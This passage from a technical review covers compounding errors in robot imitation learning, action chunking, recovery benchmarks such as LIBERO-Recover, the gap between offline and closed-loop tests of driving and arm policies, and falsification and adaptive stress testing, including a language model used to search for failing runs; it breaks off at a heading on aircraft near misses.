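The error rate ε counts each action as right or wrong, which suits a choice between a few options. A hand displacement almost never equals the operator's exactly, so nearly every action counts as wrong and the bound is useless. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, study the size of the errors instead. They prove that the error in a run can be larger than the error on the operator's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

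This can happen even when the robot is stable, meaning that the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially, and stays stable under the operator's control. The result applies to learned policies that respond smoothly to the current state and either are not random or add the same random noise in every state.

The proof uses two hypothetical robots, each with its own operator, whose demonstrations do not contain enough information to tell the robots apart. Each operator's way of acting stabilises their own robot but would destabilise the other. Both robots would be stable under a policy that did nothing, but that policy wouldn't imitate either operator. Any policy that fits the demonstrations well destabilises one of the two robots, and its small errors then multiply. This is a constructed worst case, so it doesn't predict what a typical arm will do, but it shows that a stable robot can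 become unstable under a policy that closely matches the demonstrations.

Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that if the robot's own dynamics may be unstable, no method that learns only from an operator's demonstrations can rule out exponential growth in errors. But if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the usual path, ordinary imitation is enough to limit errors. For discrete actions, errors grow at most polynomially with T, and Simchowitz and colleagues note that a suitable training loss can sometimes remove the dependence on T.

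### Blocks of motion

Executing actions in chunks can stop the exponential growth, according to Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. Their result requires the robot to be stable without any help from the policy. To define this, they compare two runs that start in states s₁ and s₁′ and receive actions aₖ and aₖ′:

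‖sₜ − sₜ′‖ ≤ C ρᵗ⁻¹ ‖s₁ − s₁′‖ + C Σₖ ρᵗ⁻¹⁻ᵏ ‖aₖ − aₖ′‖

The sum runs over all steps before t, C is a constant of at least 1, and ρ lies between 0 and 1. The starting difference and the effects of different actions therefore both shrink by the factor ρ at every step, much as with g = 0.9 in the cup example. Low-level controllers often provide this stability. For example, the impedance controller on the Stanford arm pulls the hand towards the requested position from wherever it is.

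While the robot executes a chunk of actions, the policy doesn't react to its own deviation and so can't amplify it, and the controller has time to reduce it. If the executed chunks are long enough, the error over the whole run stays within a constant factor of the error on the demonstrations, however long the run lasts. The chunks can be fairly short, but there is no such guarantee if the robot predicts many actions and replans after executing only the first.

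Zhang and colleagues warn that chunking is not a complete solution, because it depends on this stability. For robots without it, they recommend adding small random changes to the operator's commands in some of the demonstrations. The robot executes the changed commands, but the recording keeps the original ones as the correct answers. The training data then include positions slightly off the path, along with the commands for returning to it.

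In *LIBERO-Recover*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that simulated arms that had just failed at a task recovered less often as chunks lengthened from 4 to 32 actions executed per plan. This is compatible with the case for long chunks, which concerns a different kind of error. A low-level controller can bring the hand back to its path, but it can't bring back a bowl that the hand has knocked over. After such an event the robot needs a new image, which a long chunk delays.

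### When the same pose is safe or dangerous

The remaining actions in a partly executed chunk are a form of memory, and they affect safety. Suppose a robot's hand is moving at 0.5 m/s when a person reaches into its path 10 cm ahead. Leaving aside the time for computing and braking, a robot that uses a new image 0.02 s later has moved only 1 cm when it responds. If the robot has just begun a half-second chunk, its hand moves 25 cm before new images affect the plan, so it strikes the person. The pose, speed and scene are the same in both cases, so a map of dangerous poses would have to mark this pose as both safe and unsafe. For a robot that works in chunks, an estimate of the probability of failure has to include the remaining actions as well as the physical state.

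Robots can also fail because they remember too little. In one run, an arm missed a bowl and then carried its empty gripper towards the plate as if it were holding the bowl. When Liu and colleagues gave two models earlier images as well as the current one, OpenVLA-OFT's recovery rate rose from 24.6% to 30.0% on one group of tasks and from 19.3% to 24.7% on another. GR00T N1.5 gained less.

### Contact and repeated runs

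The factor g describes deviations that grow or shrink gradually, but contact can change the outcome abruptly. When objects were in new positions in the ALOHA tests by Zhang and colleagues, two of the VLAs moved the gripper to roughly the right place about 80% of the time, but often failed because it was off by less than 1 cm. Liu and colleagues shifted objects by up to 2 cm before their recovery tests, and one shift left a bowl touching a wine bottle. A few millimetres may not matter while the hand moves through free space, but they can determine whether the fingers close around an object or push it away.

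Real robots produce such differences by themselves. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (Yu and Qiu, 2026) lists play in the joints, delays, jitter, poor repeatability and imperfect camera calibration among the sources of randomness in a low-cost tabletop arm. Many VLAs also sample their actions, so the same image can lead to different chunks. Two attempts from the same starting position therefore begin to differ almost at once and can be entirely different after the first contact, so the least safe moment of one attempt may never occur in the next.

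This makes it risky to judge a repair by a few repetitions. On the SO-101, the VLA π0.5 packed all the snacks into a box in 11 of 20 attempts. If attempts are independent and each has a 55% chance of success, three attempts would all succeed 17% of the time even if the engineer had changed nothing. Yu and Qiu's counts don't show how much of the variation between attempts comes from randomness in the arm's hardware.

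### How often robots recover

A mistake may also do no lasting harm, because the policy corrects it. Yu and Qiu tested this on the real arm, counting a recovery whenever a policy restored a valid state after a failure and carried on without help. They trained four policies on 100 demonstrations of each of four tasks: moving a pen, sorting blocks by colour, packing snacks and putting a pen in a holder. Each policy attempted each task 20 times, for a total of 320 runs.

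| Policy | Successful runs | Recoveries, all tasks | Recoveries, packing |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 45 of 80 | 8 of 26 | 6 of 12 |
| Wall-X | 41 of 80 | 8 of 39 | 5 of 17 |
| ACT | 27 of 80 | 2 of 31 | 0 of 17 |
| SmolVLA | 26 of 80 | 1 of 31 | 0 of 16 |

If π0.5's six recoveries in the packing task came from six different successful runs, more than half of its 11 successes contained a mistake. A tester who stopped each run at the first mistake would have counted those six runs as failures. But in colour sorting, π0.5 had eight recorded chances to recover and Wall-X had 16, and neither recovered once, so a good recovery rate on one task doesn't carry over to another. The figures also depend on what the researchers counted as a chance to recover. π0.5 failed 18 sorting runs, but they recorded only eight such chances.

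Liu and colleagues tested recovery on a much larger scale, though only in simulation. They ran several policies on the 130 LIBERO tasks, saved the states where something had gone wrong, and sorted 2,178 of them into four levels. At level 1 the robot only has to repeat the failed action. At level 2 it has to adapt the action, for instance by grasping from another side. At level 3 it has to restore an object first, and at level 4 it has to clear something else out of the way. Six models then had ten attempts at each state, half starting with the gripper open and half with it closed, and up to 26 seconds to finish the original task. The table gives the best recovery rate among the six models.

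| Group of tasks | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 40.8% | 13.2% | 14.2% | 12.4% |
| LIBERO-Object | 56.4% | 41.9% | 35.2% | 12.2% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 56.9% | 41.8% | 8.9% | 3.9% |
| LIBERO-100 | 39.4% | 20.6% | 17.6% | 0.0% |

The same models do far better from ordinary starting positions. OpenVLA-OFT completed 94.5% to 98.4% of attempts on the four groups of standard tasks, but only 15.6% to 32.6% from failed states. The differences between individual models are less reliable. The published recovery rates for π0 and OpenVLA-OFT are identical in 7 of 16 places, which is unlikely for two different models and may be an error.

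These rates probably understate how often policies correct everyday slips. Liu and colleagues define a failure as a state from which carrying on would not complete the task, so the benchmark leaves out slips that the policy corrects as it goes. Half the attempts also start with the gripper closed, which makes them harder.

Once a policy has failed, further attempts can make matters worse. On LIBERO-100, average success fell from 26.2% before the failure to 0.3% after it. Liu and colleagues suggest that repeated unsuccessful attempts push the scene into less and less familiar states. In one case, an arm that should have moved a bowl aside kept reaching for the bottle behind it and knocked the bowl further out of place.

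Adding 3,184 recoveries recorded by human operators to the ordinary training demonstrations raised GR00T N1.5's recovery rate only from 17.8% to 21.2%. Its success rate on the standard tasks barely changed, from 86.5% to 87.2%, so the policy may still fail to detect its own mistakes during a task.

### When a failure is sharp

Some failures do have a single bad instant. In their ALOHA tests, Zhang and colleagues found grippers that opened too early or too late, as well as gradual drift. Dong and colleagues also recorded a spill that followed from one action, an early release.

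Liu and colleagues give an example in which a run went from recoverable to unrecoverable within a few seconds at most. They saved the state of a simulated bowl-stacking run once a second and restarted the policy from each saved state. The policy still completed the task from the two states before the failure, but from none of the later ones. This was a single run, however, and the restarts by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues showed that the chance of recovery does not always fall steadily.

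Whether a failure comes from a single moment or builds up over many depends mainly on how quickly deviations fade in the feedback loop and whether the robot can undo its actions. If deviations fade quickly, small errors can't build up, and it takes one large or irreversible action, such as opening the gripper over a gap, to cause a failure. Failures spread out over time when deviations persist or grow, when the policy gets less accurate as the robot leaves familiar states, and when the policy has to make many decisions before anything brings the robot back. Longer tasks make this worse, while demonstrations that include small deviations and their corrections make it less likely.

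One run can combine gradual drift with a sudden change. The cup drifts towards the jar a tenth of a millimetre at a time, but the jar tips over in an instant. The failed packing runs on the SO-101 may be similar. Yu and Qiu recorded an unstable grasp, repeated motions and a mismatch between the policy's behaviour and the real scene in all 59 of them. Their counts don't show the order of events, so either a single missed grasp or several small errors together could have started each failure.

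In a simulator, an engineer can test whether a failure comes from a single action or from the feedback loop. She replaces the suspect action with a good one and lets the policy continue, repeating this several times because the runs vary randomly. If most of the new runs end well, the action is worth correcting. If the hand drifts off course again, she has to change how the loop handles deviations, for example with a stiffer controller, a different chunk length or demonstrations that begin slightly off the path.

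## Why a component's test score does not predict the robot's failures

Several research groups have checked how well a component-level test on recorded images predicts a car's safety. They measured the average error of driving networks on recordings, then used the same networks to drive.

### Steering networks tested both ways

The most direct comparison of component-level and closed-loop tests comes from two studies of networks that steer a car from camera images: *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019) and *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021). These studies call component-level testing "offline testing" and closed-loop testing "online testing".

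The networks came from a public competition run by the education company Udacity. Autumn predicts a steering angle from the apparent motion between images, while Chauffeur uses the previous 100 images. The second study added Komanda, which also uses sequences of images but takes in the whole image instead of the lower part. The competition supplied 33,808 dashboard images for training and 5,614 for testing, each with the human driver's steering angle. On the test images, the three networks were off by 0.9° to 1.4° on average.

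Ul Haq and colleagues ran both kinds of test in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator. They first checked whether the networks performed similarly on simulated and real images, by matching 92 simulated drives with stretches of the real recording that had similar steering. For Autumn and Komanda, the average error on the two versions differed by less than 2.5° in about 96% of pairs. For Chauffeur, the same was true of only 66% of pairs, and in the rest it always did worse on the simulated images.

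The main comparison used 50 randomly generated scenarios in the first study and 90 in the second, with different roads, weather and traffic. In the offline test, the simulator supplied images and the correct steering angles for the road, and a network passed if its average error was below 2.5°. In the online test, the network steered the simulated car and passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre.

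| Study and network | Passed offline | Of these, failed online | Failed offline | Of these, failed online | Verdicts disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, Autumn | 26 | 22 | 24 | 24 | 44% |
| 2019, Chauffeur | 26 | 17 | 24 | 24 | 34% |
| 2021, Autumn | 53 | 40 | 37 | 36 | 46% |
| 2021, Chauffeur | 75 | 57 | 15 | 15 | 63% |
| 2021, Komanda | 66 | 53 | 24 | 23 | 60% |

In almost all the disagreements, the offline test passed a network that then steered the car out of its lane. The opposite happened in only two scenarios. In both, the average error was just over the limit, and the road was too short for the car to drift any further.

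Passing the offline test did little to predict safe driving. In the second study, the car broke the online limit in 77% of the scenarios that the network had passed offline, compared with 83% of all scenarios. An offline failure was more informative, since 97% of those scenarios also failed online. But these networks drove so badly that most scenarios would have failed anyway. A network that rarely leaves its lane might more often drive safely in scenarios it had failed offline.

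Ul Haq and colleagues attribute the pattern to small errors adding up, as described in the previous section. In one scenario the network's error was less than 1° on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 m from the centre of its lane.

Some of the disagreement may come from where Ul Haq and colleagues set the offline limit. They wanted an error that would take the car 1 m off course, and assumed a speed of 30 km/h and 2.7 seconds for a driver to react. The car covers 22.5 m in that time, and a straight path at 2.5° to the lane would take it 1 m to the side. But a car whose front wheels stay turned 2.5° too far follows a curve, and with 2.7 m between its axles it would be about 4 m off course after the same distance. An average error of 2.5° is therefore a lenient limit if the errors all point the same way. They report that halving the limit changed the counts, but offline testing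 was still more optimistic than online testing. The rank correlation between steering error and distance from the lane centre, which doesn't depend on any limit, was below 0.5 for all three networks.

Offline testing could still save money if engineers knew in advance when to trust it. Ul Haq and colleagues looked for rules that predict when offline and online tests agree, based on 32 properties of the scenarios, such as road shape and weather. This search and the earlier tests together took more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation. No rule predicted agreement with more than 71% accuracy. The most reliable rule was that the two tests of Autumn disagree on curved roads, which held about 95% of the time. The rules also varied from one network to the next, so an engineer would have to find new ones for each network by running the online tests that offline testing was meant to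 avoid.

### Other driving networks, from 2018 to 2025

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) had already found, in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, that two models with identical prediction error can drive very differently. They were still fairly hopeful, because offline scores predicted driving quality much better when the validation data and error measure were well chosen. One of their better measures sorts each steering angle into left, straight or right and counts mismatches. Another counts an error only if it exceeds a tenth of the correct angle, so the allowed error is small on straight roads and larger in sharp bends.

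In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) ran three lane-keeping networks, including Chauffeur, on a small physical car and on a simulated copy of it. The distributions of steering angles in the two settings were statistically indistinguishable, but the cars' positions on the track differed significantly. A tester who compared only the networks' outputs would have wrongly concluded that the two cars drove alike.

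These networks are old and simple by today's standards. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the comparison with a more capable design called TransFuser, which combines camera images with laser range measurements. According to Aich and colleagues, the 2018 experiments used only the simplest towns in the driving simulator CARLA, tested steering alone, and recorded only whether the car finished its route. The new tests used 36 routes with an average length of 1.5 km, and the car had to control its speed as well as its steering. The main measure was CARLA's driving score:

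DS = (1/N) Σ RᵢPᵢ

Here N is the number of routes, Rᵢ is the share of route i that the car completed, and Pᵢ is a factor that falls with every collision or traffic violation.

Across 82 variants of the network, the offline measures from 2018 did worse than before. The left-straight-right measure had a correlation of 0.22 with the driving score, and the measure with the adjustable threshold had one of 0.56. Even the higher figure accounts for only about 31% of the variation in driving score between variants. Aich and colleagues also deliberately impaired some of the variants by switching off parts of the network at random. This widens the range of driving quality, which usually makes a correlation look stronger. An engineer choosing between two good networks would probably get less help from these measures than the correlations suggest.

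### The robot arm that didn't start

For robot arms, the usual offline score is validation loss, the error on demonstrations that the engineers kept out of training. Cui, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) remark in *Contact-Anchored Policies* that this loss correlates poorly with real performance, and they built a simulator to compare versions of their policy instead. They report no measurement of the correlation, but Cowling (2026) reports one in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, for the same type of low-cost arm on which Yu and Qiu counted recoveries.

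The arm had to pick up a green ball that lay among two red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained ACT, SmolVLA, π0.5 and Diffusion Policy on between 12 and 200 demonstrations each. Diffusion Policy starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a chunk of actions. Cowling then scored 82 trained versions on 25 other demonstrations. The score was the average difference between the policy's joint commands and the operator's, over the steps that the arm would execute before planning again. Cowling compared these scores with the results of 930 attempts on the real arm.

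Within each type of policy, versions with lower errors tended to succeed more often, mainly because more demonstrations improved both the score and the arm's performance. The correlation was no stronger than the number of demonstrations alone would produce, and it disappeared among versions trained on the same demonstrations. Four versions of SmolVLA trained on the same 200 demonstrations had errors within about 1% of one another, but they started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten attempts.

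Between types of policy, a lower error went with worse performance. With 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between error and success was +0.90. A version of Diffusion Policy had the lowest error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts. The comparison covers only five groups of policies. It is also partly unfair, because errors grow as a policy predicts further ahead, and Cowling scored Diffusion Policy over 24 steps but ACT over 100. SmolVLA and π0.5 allow a fairer comparison, since both plan 50 steps at a time. Their errors were nearly equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, yet SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of attempts and π0.5 in 73%.

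The main reason is that in many attempts the policy never moved the arm from its resting position. This happened in 96% of attempts with that version of Diffusion Policy and in 47% with SmolVLA. Testing on held-out demonstrations cannot reveal this fault, because the operator always started moving eventually. Keeping still can even improve a policy's score, because many recordings begin with a pause in which it is the correct action. When Cowling cut these pauses out of the training data, Diffusion Policy's success rose from 2 of 40 attempts to 34 of 70, while its validation scores got slightly worse. In the attempts where SmolVLA did move, its validation error predicted success well, with a rank correlation of −0.81.

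The choice of offline score also matters. As training went on, the validation loss of Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA rose two- to fivefold, while their action error stayed level or fell by up to 29%. The loss measures how well these networks remove noise added to demonstrations, not how good their final actions are. An engineer who stopped training at the lowest loss would have stopped a tenth of the way through, when the action error was up to 41% higher than at the end.

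These results come from one task in one laboratory, where the light was dimmer than in the demonstrations. In brighter light, Diffusion Policy started in 16 of 50 attempts, compared with 2 of 50 for the same versions in dim light. An arm that never moves is unlikely to hurt anyone, so the results are more about useful work than danger. But the same gap in the test data could hide a dangerous fault. If operators never press the gripper hard against the table, a test on their recordings could miss a policy that does so and keeps pushing.

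### How the better detector causes the crash

A component's score can mislead even when its errors don't accumulate. For example, two pedestrian detectors might each process 10 images a second, or 600 a minute. In one minute, Detector A misses a pedestrian in 12 images, no two of them in a row, and scores 98.0%. Detector B scores 99.0% because it misses her in only 6 images, but those 6 are consecutive, so it loses her for about 0.6 seconds.

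The planner keeps a pedestrian in its plan for 0.5 s after the last detection and then removes her. Detector A never leaves more than 0.2 s between detections, so its misses have no effect on the plan. Detector B finds her at 0.0 s, misses her from 0.1 s to 0.6 s, and finds her again at 0.7 s. Between 0.5 s and 0.7 s, the planner acts as if the road were clear.

Suppose the car is braking at 5 m/s² and would stop 1 m short of the pedestrian. At 0.5 s, when its speed is 8 m/s, the planner releases the brakes. The car travels 1.6 m before she reappears in the plan and braking resumes, so its stopping point is now 0.6 m past her. It hits her at about 2.4 m/s even if the brakes respond instantly, whereas the car with detector A stops in time.

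If misses were independent, with a 2% chance of missing her in each image, six misses in a row would happen about once in 50 years of continuous driving. But as with the braking robot, glare can last for many images, so long runs of misses are much more common than they would be if misses were independent.

An average also leaves out what was happening when the error occurred. Six missed images do no harm if the pedestrian is 100 m away on the pavement. According to Aich and colleagues, recorded driving is almost entirely uneventful. If one minute in an hour involves a close encounter, doubling the network's error during that minute raises its hourly average by less than 2%. The direction of an error can also matter more than its size. In Aich and colleagues' example of a car changing lanes on a motorway, a change to the left and a change to the right can have the same error relative to the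 human driver's path, although one is safe and the other hits a car in the next lane.

An error's effect depends on the parts that receive it. In the example, the planner filters out short gaps completely. Other calculations make errors larger. Suppose a detector locates a pedestrian waiting at the kerb to within 10 cm, which is accurate enough for steering around her. If the planner estimates her speed from two images taken 0.1 s apart, and the position errors are 10 cm in opposite directions, she appears to move 20 cm between images and seems to be walking into the road at 2 m/s. The planner can average over more images to avoid this, but it will then take longer to react when she does step out.

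Errors that are acceptable separately can also be dangerous together. The robot from the braking example stops 0.4 m short of the box when everything works. If its detector overestimates the distance by 0.3 m, the robot stops 0.1 m short. If its images arrive 0.1 s late, it travels an extra 0.2 m and stops 0.2 m short. Each part would pass a test that allowed its error. When both errors occur in the same run, they add up to 0.5 m and the robot hits the box.

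Separate tests do not show how often the two errors will coincide. If each occurs in one approach out of 100 and they are independent, they coincide once in 10,000 approaches. If dim light causes both, because the camera needs a longer exposure and the detector is less accurate, they could coincide as often as once in 100. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) treats failures that arise when modules work together as a separate subject from tests of each module.

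### Scores that take the consequences into account

A better score might fix the problem in some of these examples. If the engineer scores each detector by its longest time between detections, A gets 0.2 s and B gets 0.7 s, which ranks them correctly.

A more general method is to weight each detection error by its effect on the planner. For every recorded moment, a program runs the planner once with the detector's output and once with the true positions of all objects, then measures how far the two plans differ. Missing a parked car behind the vehicle doesn't change the plan, so that error gets no weight, but missing a pedestrian ahead for long enough changes the plan from braking to driving on.

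This kind of score applies only to the planner that produced it. With a planner that keeps pedestrians in memory for a full second, detector B's gap would be harmless, and B would be the better choice. The test also requires someone to label the true positions of all objects in the recordings, and it is still open-loop.

The evidence that better scores help is encouraging but limited. Aich and colleagues report that Schreier and colleagues (2023) found the nuScenes detection score to be more closely linked to CARLA's driving score. This common measure combines how many objects a detector finds with how accurately it describes them, and doesn't involve a planner. Codevilla and colleagues gave errors more weight at higher speeds, a seemingly sensible choice, but this did not improve the correlation with completed routes.

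Aich and colleagues themselves weight errors by the network's uncertainty, on the assumption that a network is most likely to fail in situations where it is unsure. They run the network several times on the same image, each time with different parts randomly switched off, and measure the variance uᵢ of the outputs. Their score is:

UWE = Σₜ βₜ · mean over i of [uᵢ^γ · Lₜ(aᵢ, π(oᵢ))]

Each Lₜ is an ordinary measure of the difference between the human driver's action aᵢ and the network's action π(oᵢ). The exponent γ determines how strongly uncertainty counts, and the βₜ weight the measures.

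The correlation with the driving score rose to 0.69, compared with 0.61 for the best earlier measure. It reached 0.80 when Aich and colleagues estimated uncertainty from several separately trained networks. Because they optimised the weights βₜ, part of the gain may come from fitting the weights to the networks under comparison. They also tried uncertainty weighting on small physical vehicles. It gave the best predictions in short, staged encounters with traffic lights and crossing objects, but on longer outdoor routes the plain average error correlated better with the driving score. Another weakness of the method is that it gives low weight to errors a network makes with high confidence.

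NAVSIM, a test method from 2024, comes closer to measuring consequences. It simulates the network's planned path for a short time and checks for collisions and progress, while the other road users move as they did in the recording. Aich and colleagues found that NAVSIM's score predicted driving in CARLA, where other cars react, less well than their own score did.

For robot arms, Cowling cites a 2026 study by Huang and colleagues in which action errors predicted success better when they were measured only during the critical parts of a task. Cowling also proposes an offline test for the arm that doesn't start. A program shows the policy the opening images of a demonstration and checks whether the policy's actions would move the arm within a second. This test would probably catch the fault, but Cowling thought of it only after watching hundreds of attempts on the real arm.

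Even a correlation of 0.80 only helps an assessor to rank networks, not to predict how often the best one will hit somebody or in what circumstances. Planner-weighted scores also need a handover between detector and planner, which an end-to-end policy doesn't have. Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, asked engineers at a car maker which problems in testing automated driving matter most. Five of them rated 12 questions on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave 4.0 to the question of how to adapt methods such as unit testing, in which software engineers test a single part, to end-to-end systems. They gave 4.4, one of the two highest ratings, to the question of how the choice between modular and end-to-end designs changes the testing strategy. Song and colleagues then searched for research on this second question and selected 16 papers, all mainly about generating difficult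 driving scenarios for the complete system.

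## Searching for the worst trajectory before deployment

Engineers who test the complete robot in a simulator must choose which runs to simulate. If one random run in 100,000 ends in a collision, random testing spends nearly all its time on safe runs. A search program instead uses the results of earlier runs to choose the conditions for the next one. Search methods differ in how they score a run and what they let the program change.

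### Lowering the robustness value

*Falsification* is a search for a trajectory that violates a stated safety requirement. An engineer supplies a simulator M, a requirement φ in signal temporal logic, and a range for everything the program may vary, such as starting positions, friction or the movements of other road users. The program then looks for the starting state x₀ and the inputs u that give the lowest robustness value:

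minimise ρ(φ, M(x₀, u)) over x₀ and u

As soon as the value falls below zero, the program has a failing run and can stop.

Engineers have to use a few numbers to describe each input that changes over time, or there would be far too many possibilities. In the simulated-car benchmark that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use, the program chooses seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spaced evenly over 50 seconds, and the simulator fills in the values between them. Full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards produces the near miss described earlier, with a score of +0.42. With full throttle at all seven points, the car reaches a speed of 120.2 within the first 20 seconds and scores −0.21, which violates the requirement.

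The braking robot shows how the score guides a search. Suppose the program may vary the robot's speed v, and the robot must stay at least 0.2 m from the box for the whole run. It brakes 2 m from the box and needs 0.3v + v²/4 metres to stop, so its score is:

ρ = 1.8 − 0.3v − v²/4

A run at 1 m/s scores 1.25 and a run at 2 m/s scores 0.2. Because the score falls as speed rises, the program next tries 2.2 m/s, which scores −0.07. In that run the robot stops 13 cm from the box, so it breaks the requirement but doesn't collide.

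The score can also fail to guide the search. Suppose the program keeps the speed at 2 m/s and instead chooses when the detector misses a single image. Every choice before 2.0 s gives a score of exactly 0.2, because the robot doesn't need to brake yet. These identical scores give no sign that a miss at 2.0 s would be worse. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues had the same problem with requirements about a car's gears. Gears change in whole steps, so the robustness value stayed at fixed levels such as 0.5 while the inputs changed.

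Much falsification research therefore concerns better ways to choose the next run. A program called FReaK, for example, fits a simpler linear model to the runs so far, calculates which inputs would give the lowest score in that model, and tries them in the simulator. It had the best previous result on 20 of the 21 requirements in the comparison by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues.

### A language model as the search program

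In that 2026 comparison, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a large language model to choose the runs. The prompt contains the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the ten most recent runs, each with its score, some of its output values, and the instant that determined the score. The model returns one new set of inputs, the simulator runs it, and the result goes into the next prompt.

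GPT-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI, was tested ten times on each requirement and ranked first, or tied for first, on 14 of the 21. On six requirements, its first proposal caused a violation in all ten tests. One of the six was the speed limit of 120. FReaK needed 4.8 simulations on average to break that limit, and random sampling never broke it in up to 1,500 simulations per test.

The names in the prompt made much of the difference. An even smaller model, GPT-5-nano, needed 25.2 simulations on average to find inputs that broke the speed limit when its prompt listed the inputs only by number, and it failed in one of ten tests. It needed 1.4 simulations when the prompt named the throttle, the brake and the speed and stated the requirement. With that information, a model can use what it has learned about cars to work out that full throttle and no braking lead to high speed.

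The method did badly where common sense was less useful. GPT-5-mini broke a requirement on a neural network controller in only one of ten tests, while random sampling broke it in all ten, after 38.6 simulations on average. GPT-5-mini also never broke two of the gear requirements. Its limit of 100 simulations per test, compared with 1,500 for the other programs, may explain some of these failures. It took about 82 seconds per simulation on the car benchmark, so the method makes most sense when the simulations themselves are slow.

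The benchmarks are simulated cars, aircraft and other control systems, and none involves a robot arm with a vision-language-action model. They are also public, so a language model may have seen them in training. For a learned arm, the input names would suggest trying a heavy or slippery object, but probably not an unusual camera view that happens to confuse the network.

### Finding the perception errors that matter

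A search over camera images has to cover far more possibilities. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels contains 1.8 million numbers, each with 256 possible values. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) narrow the search by first working out when a perception error could make a difference.

Their main example is a simulated car with an emergency braking system, approaching a stationary vehicle. Radar measures the distance up to 30 m. Beyond that, the system relies on a camera and an image classifier, a network that detects whether there is a vehicle ahead. If the classifier finds one, the system enters a warning mode and can later brake automatically. The requirement is that the distance stays above zero. The search covers initial speeds up to 40 mph and initial distances up to 60 m.

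In *compositional falsification*, a program searches the whole system twice without using any images. One search assumes that the classifier is always right. Any collision it finds, such as one that begins too fast and too close, has nothing to do with perception errors. The other search assumes that the classifier is always wrong. Any run that stays safe even then doesn't depend on the classifier. This leaves the starts that are safe with a perfect classifier but end in a collision with a useless one:

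region of uncertainty = (safe with a perfect classifier) minus (safe with an always-wrong classifier)

A second program then tests the real classifier only on images from this region. Dreossi and colleagues generated pictures of a car on a desert road, varying its sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They spread 1,000 test pictures evenly over the possible combinations and interpolated between the results to estimate where the classifier fails. The well-known network AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road, perhaps because it had seen too few of them in training.

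Finally, the errors go back into the simulation of the whole system. The table shows the smallest distance between the simulated car and the stationary vehicle in eight runs with AlexNet. Negative values apparently mean that the car drove through the vehicle.

| Initial speed | Initial distance | Stationary car in the image | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | missed | −24.60 m |
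| 27 mph | 45 m | missed | −23.86 m |
| 31 mph | 56 m | missed | −24.38 m |
| 24 mph | 35 m | missed | 7.40 m |
| 25 mph | 45 m | missed | 7.67 m |
| 28 mph | 50 m | missed | 9.93 m |
| 27 mph | 45 m | detected, further to the side | 9.09 m |
| 31 mph | 56 m | detected, further to the side | 12.41 m |

At 25 mph, the same kind of error is harmless when the car starts from 45 m but causes a collision from 40 m. At 24 mph, however, the car is safe even from 35 m. A test of the classifier alone would count all six misses equally. Dreossi and colleagues also found an isolated error in another network, Inception-v3, with the vehicle less than 5 m away, but it didn't affect safety because the system uses radar at that distance.

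They tried a simpler version of the method in another driving simulator, where the car had to brake for cows. The network classified 95% of its validation images correctly. They varied the cow's position, rotation and the amount of red in the image to find pictures that the network got wrong, then placed those cows on the road. Most of the errors led to a collision.

The method can only find errors that arise from variations an engineer thinks to include. The emergency-braking example had three such variations, all in one desert scene, and a person had to specify how distance in the simulator corresponds to a position in the picture. The method also needs a point between perception and control where the program can substitute a perfect or useless classifier. An end-to-end policy has no such point, so an engineer would have to search the images and the motion together.

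### The most probable path to a failure

The run with the lowest robustness value may be too unlikely to be of interest. If a search program can steer other cars, it can always make one swerve into the robot's path at the last moment. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore look for the most probable path to a failure:

maximise Πₜ p(xₜ | sₜ), provided that the run ends in a failure

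Here xₜ is the disturbance at step t, such as a gust of wind or a movement by a pedestrian, and p(xₜ | sₜ) is its probability density in state sₜ. The engineer has to supply this probability model, which the other methods in this section don't need.

*Adaptive stress testing* turns the problem into reinforcement learning. A second agent chooses the disturbances and receives a reward:

- R_E, a fixed reward, if the run ends in a failure
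- −d if the run ends without one, where d is the miss distance
- log p(xₜ | sₜ) at each step before the end

The miss distance guides the agent towards failures. Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among failing runs the most probable one earns the highest reward. All failures earn the same R_E, so the agent gets no extra reward for a more severe collision.

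For the braking robot, suppose the detector takes an image every 0.1 s, starting at 0.0 s. In each image it has a 1% chance of losing the box, and after a loss it has a 10% chance per image of finding the box again for good. Once the robot starts to brake, it continues until it stops. If the detector loses the box at 1.0 s, the probability of the path to a collision is 0.99¹⁰ × 0.01 × 0.9¹² = 0.26%, counting images up to the point of no return at 2.2 s. If it loses the box at 2.0 s, the probability is 0.99²⁰ × 0.01 × 0.9² = 0.66%. Of the two, adaptive stress testing would return the later loss, which is more likely because it takes only three missed images.

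Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that no other failure can be more probable than the one this method looks for. But many less probable paths to failure can have a higher combined probability. The detector can lose the box at any of 21 images and cause a collision, with a total probability of 6.3%, almost ten times that of the most probable path.

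### Near misses between aircraft

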